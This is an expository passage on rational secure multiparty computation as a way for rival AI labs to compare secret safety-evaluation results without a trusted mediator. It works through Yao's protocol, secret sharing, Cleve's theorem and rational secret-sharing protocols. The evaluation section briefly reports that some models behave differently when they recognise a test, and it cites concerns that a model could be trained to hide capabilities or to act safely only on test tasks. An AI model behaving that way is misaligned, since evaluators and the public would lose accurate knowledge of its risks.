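# Rational secure multiparty computation in place of a trusted mediator among AI developers

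## The question, the parties and the tools

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography whose protocols let several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs while learning nothing beyond the output. Rational MPC is a newer branch that uses game theory. It doesn't assume that some parties are honest, and its protocols are designed so that each party would choose to follow them out of self-interest.

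AI developers are one group that might use rational secure multiparty computation. They test their models for dangerous behaviour, and each has reason to question whether its rivals report their results accurately. They could settle these doubts by giving their models, tests and results to a mediator they all trust, but such a mediator is hard to find. This section therefore asks whether a protocol could do the mediator's job, and for which safety claims.

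### Safety evaluations and the secrets around them

A safety evaluation is a test of a trained model's behaviour. In the simplest kind, an evaluator sends the model a fixed set of prompts, say a thousand requests for help with something harmful, and counts the replies that break an agreed rule. Other evaluations measure whether the model has a dangerous skill, such as the ability to assist in a cyberattack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes evaluations of model capabilities as almost ubiquitous but greatly varying in rigour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments base major release decisions partly on evaluations, even though good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use and some models act differently when they recognise a test. Cryptography can at best establish that a score came from a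 particular model on a particular test, which does not solve any of these problems.

Even that much is hard to establish, because developers keep most of the relevant information secret. The most valuable secret is the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it does. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe the other secrets in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Details of architecture and training are commercially valuable to competitors because better methods reach the same performance with less computing. Training data is expensive to assemble, may contain users' private material, and can expose the developer to copyright claims. Developers also leave many of their internal test results unpublished.

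Whoever writes a test also needs to keep its prompts secret. Once a developer has seen them, its next model may be trained on them, accidentally or deliberately, which makes the score much less meaningful. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models examined. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, call the deliberate version "teaching to the test". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises a worse possibility, that a developer could train its model to hide a capability on exactly the tasks in the test, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

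Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software weakened the emission controls whenever the car was not being tested. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when an evaluation is happening and runs the model itself. Some test prompts are also hazardous in themselves, because a serious test of knowledge about weapons has to include some of that knowledge. An evaluator who sends prompts through a developer's ordinary interface reveals them in plain text and cannot check whether the developer keeps a promise to delete them.

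These papers mostly consider an outside evaluator. The conflict is worse between rival developers, because each owns a model and wrote a test, and the other party is a competitor.

### Three labs and three questions

Three imaginary labs, A, B and C, each have a secret model and a secret test. They might want to settle three kinds of question.

- The comparison question: did every lab's model stay under an agreed failure rate? Say the limit is six failures per thousand prompts. No lab wants to publish its own figure.
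- The cross-test question: how does lab A's secret model score on lab B's secret test?
- The deployment question: is the model that went through the test the one that lab A deploys?

A mediator, or trusted third party, collects private inputs, computes an agreed function and returns the result. In principle, a mediator makes all three questions easy. For the comparison question, it takes three numbers and returns yes or no. For the cross-test question, it takes lab A's weights and lab B's prompts, runs the model on the prompts, reports the score to both labs and deletes everything. For the deployment question, it keeps a copy or fingerprint of the tested weights and compares it with what lab A is running for its customers.

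That last job requires somebody to keep checking lab A's machines for as long as the model is in service, whereas a comparison or a cross-test ends when the computation does. Lab A may well be tempted to swap models because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, the version that sells best may not be the one that tests best.

They also list a neutral intermediary as a possible solution, but caution that developers would have to give up some control and that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. The intermediary would also hold the weights of several leading labs in one place, which would make it a very attractive target for theft. In practice, developers mostly give outside evaluators access on their own terms.

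### The millionaires' problem

The idea that a conversation could replace the mediator goes back to Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982). In its example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing anything more about their wealth. In the general problem, $m$ people hold private values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and want to learn $f(x_1, \dots, x_m)$ without revealing anything else about those values.

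In Yao's first solution, Alice has $i$ million and Bob has $j$ million, where $i$ and $j$ are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has a public encryption function that anyone can use to encrypt messages, but only she can decrypt them.

1. Bob picks a large random number $x$ and encrypts it with Alice's function. Call the result $k$. He sends Alice the number $k - j + 1$.
2. Alice takes that number and the nine that follow it, and decrypts all ten. The $j$-th number in her list is $k$, so it decrypts to Bob's $x$. The other nine decrypt to noise. To Alice all ten look alike, so she learns nothing about $j$.
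3. Alice replaces each result by its remainder after division by a large random prime. She leaves the first $i$ remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the list along with the prime.
4. Bob looks only at the $j$-th entry. If it equals the remainder of his own $x$, then Alice left it alone, so $i \geq j$. If it is off by one, $i < j$. He tells Alice the answer.

Alice sends remainders in step 3 to hide her fortune from Bob. If she sent the full decrypted numbers, he could encrypt each one again, see where her additions begin, and work out the amount.

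This protocol slows down quickly as the range of possible fortunes grows, because the list is as long as that range. Yao also showed that two parties can privately compute any yes-or-no function that they can write as a circuit of logic gates, with communication that grows in proportion to the circuit's size. MPC therefore has a very wide scope in principle, limited by the computation and communication it requires.

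The toy version has two weaknesses. The first is that Bob learns the answer before Alice and can lie to her about it. Yao found a way to make such lies very likely to fail. The second is that Alice can behave as if she had a different fortune. Yao argued that no protocol can prevent this. A protocol can at most ensure that there is no other way to cheat.

Later cryptographers defined security by comparing a protocol with a mediator. *Cryptography and Game Theory* (Dodis and Rabin, 2007) presents a definition based on an ideal world where a trusted party collects the inputs and returns the outputs. A protocol is secure if some attacker in the ideal world could achieve anything that an attacker can learn or bring about in the real exchange of messages. MPC is therefore meant to be as good as a perfectly trustworthy mediator, but it also can't prevent anything that such a mediator could not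 have prevented.

### Adding three secrets by hand

Most modern protocols for three or more parties rely on secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces so that only a large enough set of pieces reveals it. In additive secret sharing, the pieces add up to the value, and recovering it requires all of them.

Suppose labs A, B and C counted 3, 5 and 4 failures per thousand prompts and want to know the total. They work modulo 101, which means they subtract 101 from any sum until it is below 101. Lab A draws two random numbers between 0 and 100, here 40 and 70, and chooses a third so that all three add up to its count of 3 modulo 101. The third number is 95, because 40 + 70 + 95 = 205, and 205 − 202 = 3. Lab A keeps 40, sends 70 to lab B and sends 95 to lab C. The other two labs do the same with their own counts.

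| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's figure | 40 | 70 | 95 | 3 |
| Lab B's figure | 12 | 88 | 6 | 5 |
| Lab C's figure | 60 | 21 | 24 | 4 |
| Column sum modulo 101 | 11 | 78 | 24 | 12 |

Each lab then adds up the column it holds and announces the sum. Lab A announces 11, lab B 78 and lab C 24. These add up to 113, which is 12 modulo 101, the true total. (The modulus has to be larger than any total that could plausibly occur, or the answer wraps around.)

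No lab has revealed its figure. Lab B holds the piece 70 from lab A, but 70 is a random number and would have been just as likely if lab A had counted 50 failures. Even if labs B and C pooled the pieces 70 and 95 before the announcements, they would learn nothing about lab A's figure, because it is 3 if lab A's remaining piece is 40, 4 if that piece is 41, and so on for every possible figure.

The total itself reveals some information. Lab A now knows that its rivals' figures add up to 9. If labs B and C share their figures, they can subtract 5 and 4 from 12 to get lab A's exact figure. A mediator who announced the total would have leaked just as much, so the leak comes from the function rather than the protocol, and labs have to choose both with equal care.

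The total is the wrong function for the comparison question, because figures of 10, 1 and 1 also add up to 12 and one of them breaks the limit of six. It is better for each lab to share a 1 if it broke the limit and a 0 if it did not. A total of 0 then means that every lab passed. Any other total reveals how many labs failed, and hiding that number requires multiplication on the pieces. Each lab can add pieces privately, but the labs have to exchange messages to multiply two shared values. These messages hardly matter for three numbers, but they do for the cross-test question, because a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces.

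Organisations already use MPC on the smaller kind of problem. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes a study of pay gaps in Boston, for which employers submitted salary data they had been unwilling to share directly. It also describes an auction of Danish sugar-beet contracts in which farmers hid their bids, and so their costs, from the only company in the country that processed the crop. Both cases resemble the comparison question, because competitors or trading partners each supplied a few numbers to get a result that everybody wanted. The book also covers the cross-test set-up, in which one side holds a private model and the other a private test input, but as a research topic rather than a deployment.

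### Malicious parties and self-interested ones

Whether a protocol is safe depends on what one expects of the parties running it. Cryptographers usually sort parties into a few types. An honest party follows the instructions. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows them too, but studies every message it receives for hints about the others' secrets. A malicious party may do anything. A covert party falls between semi-honest and malicious, because it cheats only if it expects to get away with it. In security proofs, a single adversary controls all the faulty parties, up to some maximum number.

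The addition protocol above is secure against a semi-honest lab but not a malicious one. If lab C announces 20 when it should have announced 24, the total comes out as 8 and no other lab notices. Only lab C can work out the true total, because it knows how far off its announcement was. Protocols that withstand malicious parties add checks to catch such false announcements, which take more computation and communication.

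Game theorists start from a different picture. Nobody is honest and nobody is malicious; every player wants something. A utility function $u_i$ gives a number to each possible outcome for player $i$, with higher numbers for outcomes that the player prefers. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, if $a_i$ is player $i$'s strategy and $a_{-i}$ stands for everybody else's, then for every player $i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

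$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \leq u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

*Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* (Katz, 2008) uses a small game to show how this works and what a mediator adds. Two players each choose a cautious or a bold move. If both are cautious, each gets 2. If one is bold and the other cautious, the bold one gets 3 and the cautious one 1. If both are bold, both get 0. Mutual caution is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to the bold move and get 3. It is an equilibrium for one player to be bold and the other cautious, or for each to toss a coin to choose a move, which earns them 1.5 each on average.

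A mediator could pick at random among the three outcomes other than mutual boldness and privately tell each player only their own move. A player who hears "cautious" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard "cautious" or "bold", expects 1.5 from either move, and so has no reason to disobey. A player who hears "bold" will get 3. Each player now averages 2. The scheme depends on secrecy, because a player who hears "cautious" and learns that the other heard the same will go bold and get 3. Dodis and Rabin note more generally that privacy is the goal for cryptographers but a means to an end for game theorists.

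A designer choosing between these two pictures of AI labs cannot rely on one to cover the other, and Katz calls them incomparable. The security proof for a protocol that tolerates one malicious lab out of three assumes that the other two follow instructions, even against their own interests. If all three would rather skip a burdensome step, the proof no longer applies. A different protocol might use deterrence, making good behaviour worthwhile for any lab that cares about its reputation. That protocol fails if intruders who want only to wreck the result take over lab C's machines, because they do not care what lab C loses.

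The gap is narrower for plain Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no party gain by deviating while the others follow the protocol. The designer can therefore assume that the others comply. Katz observes that if a protocol fully withstands a given number of malicious parties, and never lets them learn the output while denying it to the rest, then a self-interested coalition of that size has nothing to gain by deviating. But protocols that strong do not exist for every setting, and a Nash equilibrium is a rather weak prediction of what people will do, since a game can have several.

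Katz also warns that a designer may not know the parties' utilities. This matters a lot here because a theorem about rational labs holds only for the preferences it assumes, and a lab might care about learning its rivals' results, keeping them from learning its own, looking careful in public, or limiting its computing bill.

### What a replacement for the mediator must secure

The labs also need commitments. A commitment is a published code that fixes a value without revealing it. A lab can make one by running its weights, together with a long random string, through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same code. The random string protects secrets that have few possible values. Without it, anyone could uncover a committed failure count by hashing every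 number from 0 to 1,000 and seeing which one matches. If lab A publishes a commitment to its weights before a test, it cannot later pass off another model as the tested one to anyone who can check the code, though it could still have committed to the wrong model in the first place.

To replace the mediator, a protocol must ensure that the labs take part and finish, that their inputs are true, and that their secrets stay private.

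Cryptographers designed MPC to keep each party's inputs secret, and it does so as long as not too many labs collude and the outputs don't reveal too much. Outputs can reveal private information when compared. If lab A's model is tested on 1,000 prompts and then on the same set with one prompt removed, the difference between the two failure counts shows whether the model failed on that prompt.

Ensuring that inputs are true is harder, for the reason Yao gave. A lab with 30 failures can enter 3 and then follow the protocol exactly, which is called input substitution. A mediator who only collects numbers could not prevent this either. A mediator who collects the models and runs the test has a better chance. The cross-test question is attractive for the same reason, since the computation produces the score and no lab has to report it. But lab A can still enter a better-behaved model than the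 one it sells, so the labs would also have to settle the deployment question of whether the tested model is the one being sold.

The labs must also be willing to take part and to finish. In the addition example, once labs B and C have announced 78 and 24, lab A can add its own 11 and get the answer. If it then stays silent, labs B and C cannot work out the answer. A lab that gains from knowing what its rivals do not will stay silent, and since labs B and C can expect this, neither has much reason to announce first. The same problem arises whenever self-interested parties have to reconstruct a shared secret, and it is known as rational secret sharing.

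## Why self-interested parties quit early, and protocols that hide the last round

Cryptographers faced the problem of parties quitting early long before they applied game theory to it, and their main negative result dates from 1986.

### Cleve's theorem

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two parties who try to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. Each party ends with a bit, 0 or 1, and the two bits should match. Either party may quit early, and the other must still output a bit. A party's default at any point is the bit it would output if its partner quit then.

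Before the first message the two defaults are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. By the end they match nearly always. Somewhere in between, a message must pull one party's default towards the other's, and a cheat can exploit that message. Suppose the cheat wants its partner to output 0. It follows the protocol up to some round and looks at its own default. If that is 0, it sends one more message, which makes the partner's default more likely to be 0 as well, and then quits. If it is 1, it quits before sending. Cleve listed $4r+1$ quitting strategies for a protocol with $r$ rounds and averaged the bias they cause. If honest parties' bits match with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$, at least one of these strategies biases the partner's bit by

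$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4r+1}$$

or more. In a protocol of 100 rounds whose bits always match, a cheat can therefore make its partner output the favoured bit at least 50.12% of the time. That is a small bias, but cryptographers usually demand one that vanishes much faster as the protocol grows.

Cleve's theorem implies that no two-party protocol can guarantee fairness for every function. Fairness means that no party can learn the output while denying it to the others. If such a protocol existed, each party could pick a random bit and they could compute the exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The result would be a perfectly fair coin, which Cleve proved impossible. The argument extends to larger groups, because one can treat each half of the group as a single party. Beimel, Omri and Orlov (2010), in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness*, summarise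 the result as the general impossibility of fairness without an honest majority.

Although complete fairness is impossible in general without an honest majority, cryptographers have found completely fair protocols for a small number of functions, including the millionaires' problem. In *Complete Fairness in Multi-party Computation without an Honest Majority*, Gordon and Katz (2009) found the first such protocols for nontrivial functions with more than two parties.

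Three labs could also escape the theorem if two of them were sure to follow the protocol, but self-interested labs can't be relied on to do that. The cheating party in Cleve's theorem quits whenever quitting does damage, even at a loss to itself. A self-interested lab would not quit at a loss, and rational cryptography tries to use that difference.

### Why nobody sends the last piece

Halpern and Teague started the field with *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004), in which they asked what happens when every player holds a piece of a secret and no player is honest. They made three assumptions about each player's payoff.

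- U1: the payoff depends only on which players learn the secret.
- U2: a player gets more from any outcome in which it learns the secret than from any outcome in which it doesn't.
- U3: if a player's own knowledge is the same in two outcomes, and the others who learn the secret in one are only some of those who learn it in the other, the player prefers the outcome with fewer.

Suppose labs A, B and C need all three pieces to recover the total, and they announce their pieces at the same time. Lab A gets a payoff of 10 if it alone learns the total, 1 if everyone does and 0 if nobody does.

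| What the other two do | Lab A withholds its piece | Lab A sends its piece |
|---|---|---|
| Both send | Only A learns: 10 | Everyone learns: 1 |
| One sends | Nobody learns: 0 | The silent lab learns alone: below 0 |
| Neither sends | Nobody learns: 0 | Nobody learns: 0 |

Lab A's choice cannot influence the other labs, because all three act at the same time. Withholding is never worse for lab A than sending and is sometimes better, so it weakly dominates sending. The same holds for labs B and C, so nobody sends anything.

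Letting any two of the three pieces reveal the total helps a little. If all three labs send their pieces, no lab can gain by withholding its own, because the other two are enough without it. Sending is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But withholding still weakly dominates sending. For example, if only lab B sends, lab A learns the total whether or not it sends, and withholding keeps lab B from learning it.

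The labs might try to discipline each other by spreading the exchange over ten rounds and threatening to stop as soon as anyone holds back. The threat has no force in round ten, because no rounds remain, so nobody sends anything. That makes round nine the last round that matters, so nobody sends anything then either, and so on back to round one. This reasoning, called backward induction, also implies that players will betray each other in every round of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

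Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a commonly known limit on its length can meet a demanding standard, which requires the recommended strategies to form a Nash equilibrium that survives iterated deletion. This procedure removes every weakly dominated strategy, then any that have become weakly dominated in the smaller game, and so on. They extended the result from secret sharing to the joint computation of any nonconstant function. Every standard MPC protocol of the time had a known limit on its length, so the result covered all of them.

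Iterated deletion is open to dispute as a standard. Halpern and Teague note that their impossibility result does not hold for equilibrium concepts that allow a small chance of mistakes by the other players. Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache (2010), in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, point to an intuitively bad protocol that survives iterated deletion simply because none of its strategies dominates any other. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on that standard. When the labs need every piece, as in the addition example, sending in a single agreed round isn't even a Nash equilibrium.

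### The three-player coin protocol

The labs can avoid a known last round by making the ending unpredictable. In the simplest version, each lab tosses a coin and sends its piece only on heads. The labs then reveal their coins, and if any lab tossed heads but sent nothing, everyone stops for good. Otherwise, they get new pieces and try again until they learn the secret. A lab that withholds its piece on heads learns the secret alone if both others also tossed heads, which has probability 1/4 with fair coins. With the payoffs above, cheating has an expected payoff of $10/4 = 2.5$, compared with 1 for honesty, so the labs would need coins that land heads less often.

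This version also fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the lab that tossed tails receives two pieces, adds its own and learns the secret alone without cheating. Halpern and Teague fixed this by letting the labs find out whether the number of heads is odd before anyone sends a piece. The labs form a ring in which B follows A, C follows B and A follows C.

0. A trusted share issuer splits the secret three ways and sends each lab a signed piece.
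1. Each lab privately draws a bit that is 1 with probability $\alpha$. It splits the bit into two random bits whose exclusive or is the original, and sends one to each of the other labs.
2. Each lab combines its own bit, by exclusive or, with the piece it received from the next lab in the ring, and sends the result to the previous lab.
3. Each lab can now compute $p$, which is 1 if an odd number of the three original bits are 1. A lab sends its piece of the secret to the others if $p = 1$ and its own bit is 1.
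4. If $p=0$ and no lab sent a piece, or $p=1$ and exactly one did, the labs ask the issuer for fresh pieces and start over. In any other case they stop, either because they all have the secret or because somebody cheated.

For example, suppose lab A drew 1 and the other two drew 0. Lab C splits its 0 into 1 and 1, and sends one to lab A and the other to lab B. Lab B combines the 1 from lab C with its own 0 and passes the result, 1, to lab A. Lab A combines the two 1s it received with its own 1 and gets $p=1$. It now knows that its rivals' bits are equal, but not whether they are both 0 or both 1.

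| Labs that drew a 1 | What happens | Probability if $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody sends; start over | 0.512 |
| One | That lab sends; nobody learns the secret; start over | 0.384 |
| Two | Nobody sends; start over | 0.096 |
| Three | Everyone sends and everyone learns the secret | 0.008 |

Lab A is tempted only when its own bit is 1 and $p=1$. Its rivals' bits are then both 1, which had probability $\alpha^2$ at the start, or both 0, which had probability $(1-\alpha)^2$. If both are 1, lab A can withhold its piece and learn the secret alone. If both are 0, its rivals notice that a piece is missing and stop, and nobody ever learns the secret. Writing $U^+$ for the payoff from learning alone, $U$ for the payoff when everyone learns and $U^-$ for the payoff when nobody does, lab A has no reason to cheat if

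$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}\,U^+ + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}\,U^- < U.$$

With payoffs of 10, 1 and 0 this becomes $10\alpha^2 < \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$, or $9\alpha^2 < (1-\alpha)^2$. Taking square roots gives $3\alpha < 1-\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be below 1/4. At $\alpha = 0.2$ cheating succeeds once in 17 tries, so its average payoff is about 0.59, compared with 1 for honesty.

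Cheating in the earlier steps doesn't help either. Sending false pieces of its bit in step 1 has the same effect as lab A drawing the bit with different odds, which doesn't change its rivals' bits. A false message in step 2 may make the protocol fail, but it cannot give lab A the secret.

An attempt succeeds only if all three bits are 1, which has probability $\alpha^3$, so the labs need $1/\alpha^3$ attempts on average. Each attempt takes five rounds, one for each step, so the expected running time is $5/\alpha^3$ rounds. For $\alpha=0.2$, that is 125 attempts and 625 rounds. A stronger temptation to learn alone requires a smaller $\alpha$, and the expected number of attempts rises steeply because $\alpha$ is cubed. If learning alone were worth 100 instead of 10, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.091, and the labs would need more than 1,300 attempts on average.

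### Doing without the share issuer

The coin protocol depends on an honest issuer, which is awkward for anyone trying to do without a mediator. The issuer must also stay available and produce fresh pieces for every attempt, since pieces from different attempts must not add up to the secret. It signs the pieces so that the labs can't send false ones. Halpern and Teague also concluded that two players cannot share a secret rationally, even when they can't predict which round is the last.

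*Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) gives a protocol for two players. The earlier proof had tacitly assumed that the issuer always hands out pieces of the true secret. In this protocol, the issuer does so only with probability $\beta$, and otherwise hands out pieces of a bogus value, such as 5,000 when the secret is a failure count between 0 and 1,000. Everyone can recognise the bogus value once they have put the pieces together, but a single piece looks the same in both cases.

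In every iteration all players send their pieces at once. If they recover a possible value, they are done. If they recover a bogus one, they go on to the next iteration. If anyone held back, the others never send anything again. A player who holds back therefore learns the secret alone with probability $\beta$ and otherwise never learns it, so honesty pays if

$$U > \beta U^+ + (1-\beta)U^-.$$

With payoffs of 10, 1 and 0, $\beta$ must be below 1/10. Setting it to 1/17 gives a cheat the same chance of succeeding as $\alpha=0.2$ did in the coin protocol, and the players need 17 iterations on average instead of 125 attempts. If learning alone were worth 100, a little over 100 iterations would be enough on average. Both protocols require the designer to know roughly how tempted the players are to cheat. With Gordon and Katz's version, the designer can assume the labs are much greedier than they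 really are, and the running time grows only in proportion.

Their protocol also needs the issuer only at the start, when it gives each player one signed piece. In every later iteration, the players run an ordinary MPC protocol that takes in these pieces, checks the signatures, and deals out new pieces of either the true secret or a bogus one. For a general function, the players don't need an issuer even at the start, because a first MPC protocol can compute the answer and give each of them a piece of it.

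For the cross-test question, the labs would therefore run the enormous computation only once. The repeated part handles only the score, a short number, so hiding the last round would add very little work to the test.

Kol and Naor (2008), in *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information*, object that replacing the issuer with cryptography creates a known last round. A player could try one possible key per iteration in the background. After as many iterations as there are keys, it would certainly have broken the encryption and could quit with the secret, so backward induction can start from that iteration. They constructed a protocol that avoids this because the messages sent before the final iteration contain no information about the secret, even for someone with unlimited computing power. The objection has force if one takes backward induction literally, but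 it is hard to believe that a lab would quit today because of what might happen after $2^{128}$ iterations.

### Hidden answers among fake ones

Gordon and Katz's players must still send their pieces at the same moment, and payoffs still depend on whether a player "learns the secret", as if partial knowledge and good guesses did not exist. Groce and Katz (2012), in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, removed both restrictions for two parties. In their model each party finally outputs an answer, by whatever means, and payoffs depend on who is right. Lab A's payoffs are

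| | Lab B is right | Lab B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is right | $a$ | $b$ |
| Lab A is wrong | $c$ | $d$ |

with $b > a \geq d \geq c$, and lab B's follow the same pattern.

Groce and Katz first imagine that the labs have a mediator. Each lab can send its input or refuse, and if either refuses, neither receives an answer. Each lab also has a rule for guessing the answer if the other refuses. Let $u^*$ be the most lab A can expect if it refuses and makes its best guess. The labs have a strict incentive to use the mediator if $u^* < a$ for every input lab A might hold, and likewise for lab B. Groce and Katz proved that whenever this condition holds, there is a protocol that computes the function without the mediator and is a Nash equilibrium for players with realistic computing power.

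In the preparatory stage, the first of two, the labs run an ordinary MPC protocol that draws a secret number $i^*$, the iteration in which both will receive the true answer. Each iteration has the same probability $p$ of being $i^*$ if no earlier one was. The MPC protocol then prepares a list of $n$ values for each lab. From $i^*$ onwards, every value is the true answer. Before $i^*$, the values are fakes drawn from that lab's own fallback guess, so the lab could have generated them itself and learns nothing from them. The MPC protocol splits every value into two pieces and gives one to each lab.

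Next, lab B sends lab A the missing piece of lab A's first value, then lab A does the same for lab B, and they repeat this for each remaining value in the list. If one lab quits, the other outputs the last value it completed, or its fallback guess if it completed none.

Lab B cannot gain by quitting, because lab A is always one step ahead. Lab A gains only if it quits exactly at $i^*$, when it has the true answer and lab B still holds a fake. If it quits earlier, it has only a guess, and if it quits later, lab B has the answer too. When lab A sees a new value, it can't tell whether this is the true answer or a fake, provided that fakes take every possible value often enough. Let $q$ be the smallest probability with which lab A's fallback guess produces any given answer. The chance that the current iteration is $i^*$, given what lab A has seen, is then at most $p/q$, and quitting doesn't pay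 if

$$p < q\cdot\frac{a-u^*}{b-u^*}.$$

Groce and Katz illustrate the condition with the exclusive or of two random bits. A lab gets 1 if it alone is right, −1 if only its rival is right, 0 if both are wrong and 1/2 if both are right. Cooperation is worth 1/2. If lab A quits, both labs guess, each is right half the time independently of the other, and lab A expects

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot(-1)+\tfrac14\cdot 0=\tfrac18.$$

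Since 1/8 is less than 1/2, a fair protocol exists. Here $q$ is 1/2, so $p$ must be below 3/14. With $p=0.2$, the true answer arrives in the fifth iteration on average, and a list of 100 values would omit it about twice in ten billion runs.

The list has a known end, which is compatible with Halpern and Teague's theorem because the two results use different standards. Groce and Katz require only a Nash equilibrium and ignore gains too unlikely to matter, such as the gain from quitting in the last iteration, when $i^*$ has almost certainly passed.

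A year earlier, Asharov, Canetti and Hazay (2011) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*. They used the same payoffs, except that a lab got 0 if both were right. They proved that no protocol could be fair with these payoffs if it gave both parties the right answer noticeably more than half the time. They could construct fair protocols at one half or below. In one, both parties get the right answer or both get a wrong one, with equal probability, and neither gains by quitting because neither knows which they have. But for a yes-or-no question, an answer that is wrong half the time is no more informative than a coin toss.

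Groce and Katz noticed that the parties in this setting have no reason to use a protocol. A shared answer is worth 0 to each lab, and so, on average, is quitting and guessing, since the lab is equally likely to end up ahead or behind. Even with a perfect mediator, the parties would be indifferent between taking part and staying out, and they would stay out if taking part required any effort or expense. The impossibility result therefore reflects payoffs under which nobody values the shared answer, rather than a general limit on rational parties.

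The proof covers two parties. Lecture slides of the same title by Prakash (2023) present a later version for multiparty computation, which has Beimel and Orlov as additional authors.

### What the labs would have to want

By the theorem, whether a protocol would work depends on whether the labs would use a mediator if they had one. AI developers might not pass this test, and the comparison question does badly on it.

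Suppose two labs want to know whether both stayed under the limit, with the payoffs of the exclusive-or example. Lab A passed and thinks lab B passed with probability 95%. If lab A quits and lab B falls back on guessing "both passed", lab A can make the same guess. Both labs are then right 95% of the time, and otherwise lab A is wrong while lab B, which knows that it failed, is right. Quitting is therefore worth $0.95\cdot\tfrac12-0.05 = 0.425$ to lab A, compared with 0.5 for cooperating. The incentive to cooperate is strict but small, and having to spend even a modest amount of computing or staff time would eliminate it.

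Now suppose lab A failed. It knows the answer is "no" before anyone sends a message. If it quits, it still answers correctly, and lab B may well guess wrongly that both labs passed, which is lab A's favourite outcome. If lab B takes quitting as a sign that lab A failed and guesses "no", lab A does as well as it would have by cooperating. No fallback guess by lab B makes lab A strictly prefer to take part, so Groce and Katz's condition fails. The same is true of any question that one lab can answer from its own bad result alone.

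Treating silence as failure may still work in practice, because a lab that passed would hate to look as if it had failed. But that motive depends on what rivals believe about the lab, and these payoffs depend only on which labs get the right answer. Groce and Katz leave payoffs that depend on the answer itself to future work.

The cross-test question is more promising, since neither lab can know the score of lab A's secret model on lab B's secret test before they run it. But the labs may be able to guess it, and a lab that guesses much better than the other needs a stronger reason to share. Suppose lab A would guess right 90% of the time and lab B 50%, independently, and the payoffs other than $a$ stay as before. Quitting gives lab A $0.45a + 0.45 - 0.05$, so it cooperates only if $a$ is above about 0.73, meaning that it values a shared right answer at nearly three quarters as much as an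 exclusive one.

A harder requirement to meet is that the labs want the answer. Under U2, a player prefers everyone learning the secret to nobody learning it, and Groce and Katz's $a \geq d$ has a similar effect. A lab that expects an embarrassing score would prefer that nobody found out. No choice of $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $p$ helps, because such a lab would turn down a perfect mediator too. A separate problem is that it might take part with a false input. Groce and Katz's theorem covers labs that can change their inputs, but only if they would not have gained by lying to a mediator.

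On the other hand, U3 may be too pessimistic. A lab that did well on a rival's test has good reason to want others to know its score, and loses nothing when they learn it. If $b$ is no larger than $a$, quitting at the crucial moment brings no advantage, and the labs don't need to hide the last round. The protocols are most useful for answers that every lab wants but would rather have to itself, which might include how its rivals' models compare with its own on some dangerous skill.

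### Clocks and channels

Halpern and Teague assume that the labs share a clock, that every message arrives after exactly one round, and that each lab decides what to send before it sees the others' messages for that round. Gordon and Katz need only a broadcast channel, with no private channels between labs, but they also assume that the labs send simultaneously. If a lab can wait to see what the others send, every lab waits and nothing is sent.

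It is difficult to make labs reveal their pieces at the same time over the internet. Having each lab publish a commitment to its piece and open it later doesn't solve the problem, because the last lab to open can read the others' pieces and refuse to reveal its own.

Groce and Katz avoid the problem by having the labs take turns. Fuchsbauer and colleagues avoid it in secret sharing by delaying the signal that the secret was real until the next iteration. By the time a player learns it has the true secret, the others have it too. Their players don't need a broadcast channel, an issuer who stays online, or an MPC protocol in every iteration. A variant works when messages arrive late and out of order, which Halpern and Teague had conjectured to be impossible.

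This convenience requires that the payoff from everyone learning the secret exceed the payoff from a blind guess. With payoffs of 10, 1 and 0, a blind guess at a yes-or-no answer is worth 5, so no lab would use the protocol. For a secret with a thousand equally likely values, a guess is worth only 0.01, and the protocol works with $\beta$ just below 1/10. Fuchsbauer and colleagues also assume that the players have no side information about the secret, a limitation they note is unavoidable without simultaneous channels. A lab that already knows its rival's score to within a few points could recognise the true value when it appeared and quit immediately. Groce and Katz can allow for what the labs know about each other's inputs, but only if that knowledge is common when $p$ and the fakes are chosen.

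Accidents are a problem for any protocol that punishes silence by stopping for good, because a crashed server looks just like a lab that quit. If one round in 10,000 failed by chance, a coin protocol of 625 rounds would have about a 6% risk of ending in a false accusation. In Fuchsbauer and colleagues' variant for slow networks, players stop only when they receive an invalid message, so delays do no harm as long as every message eventually arrives.

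## How many labs and how many colluders: theorems on removing the mediator

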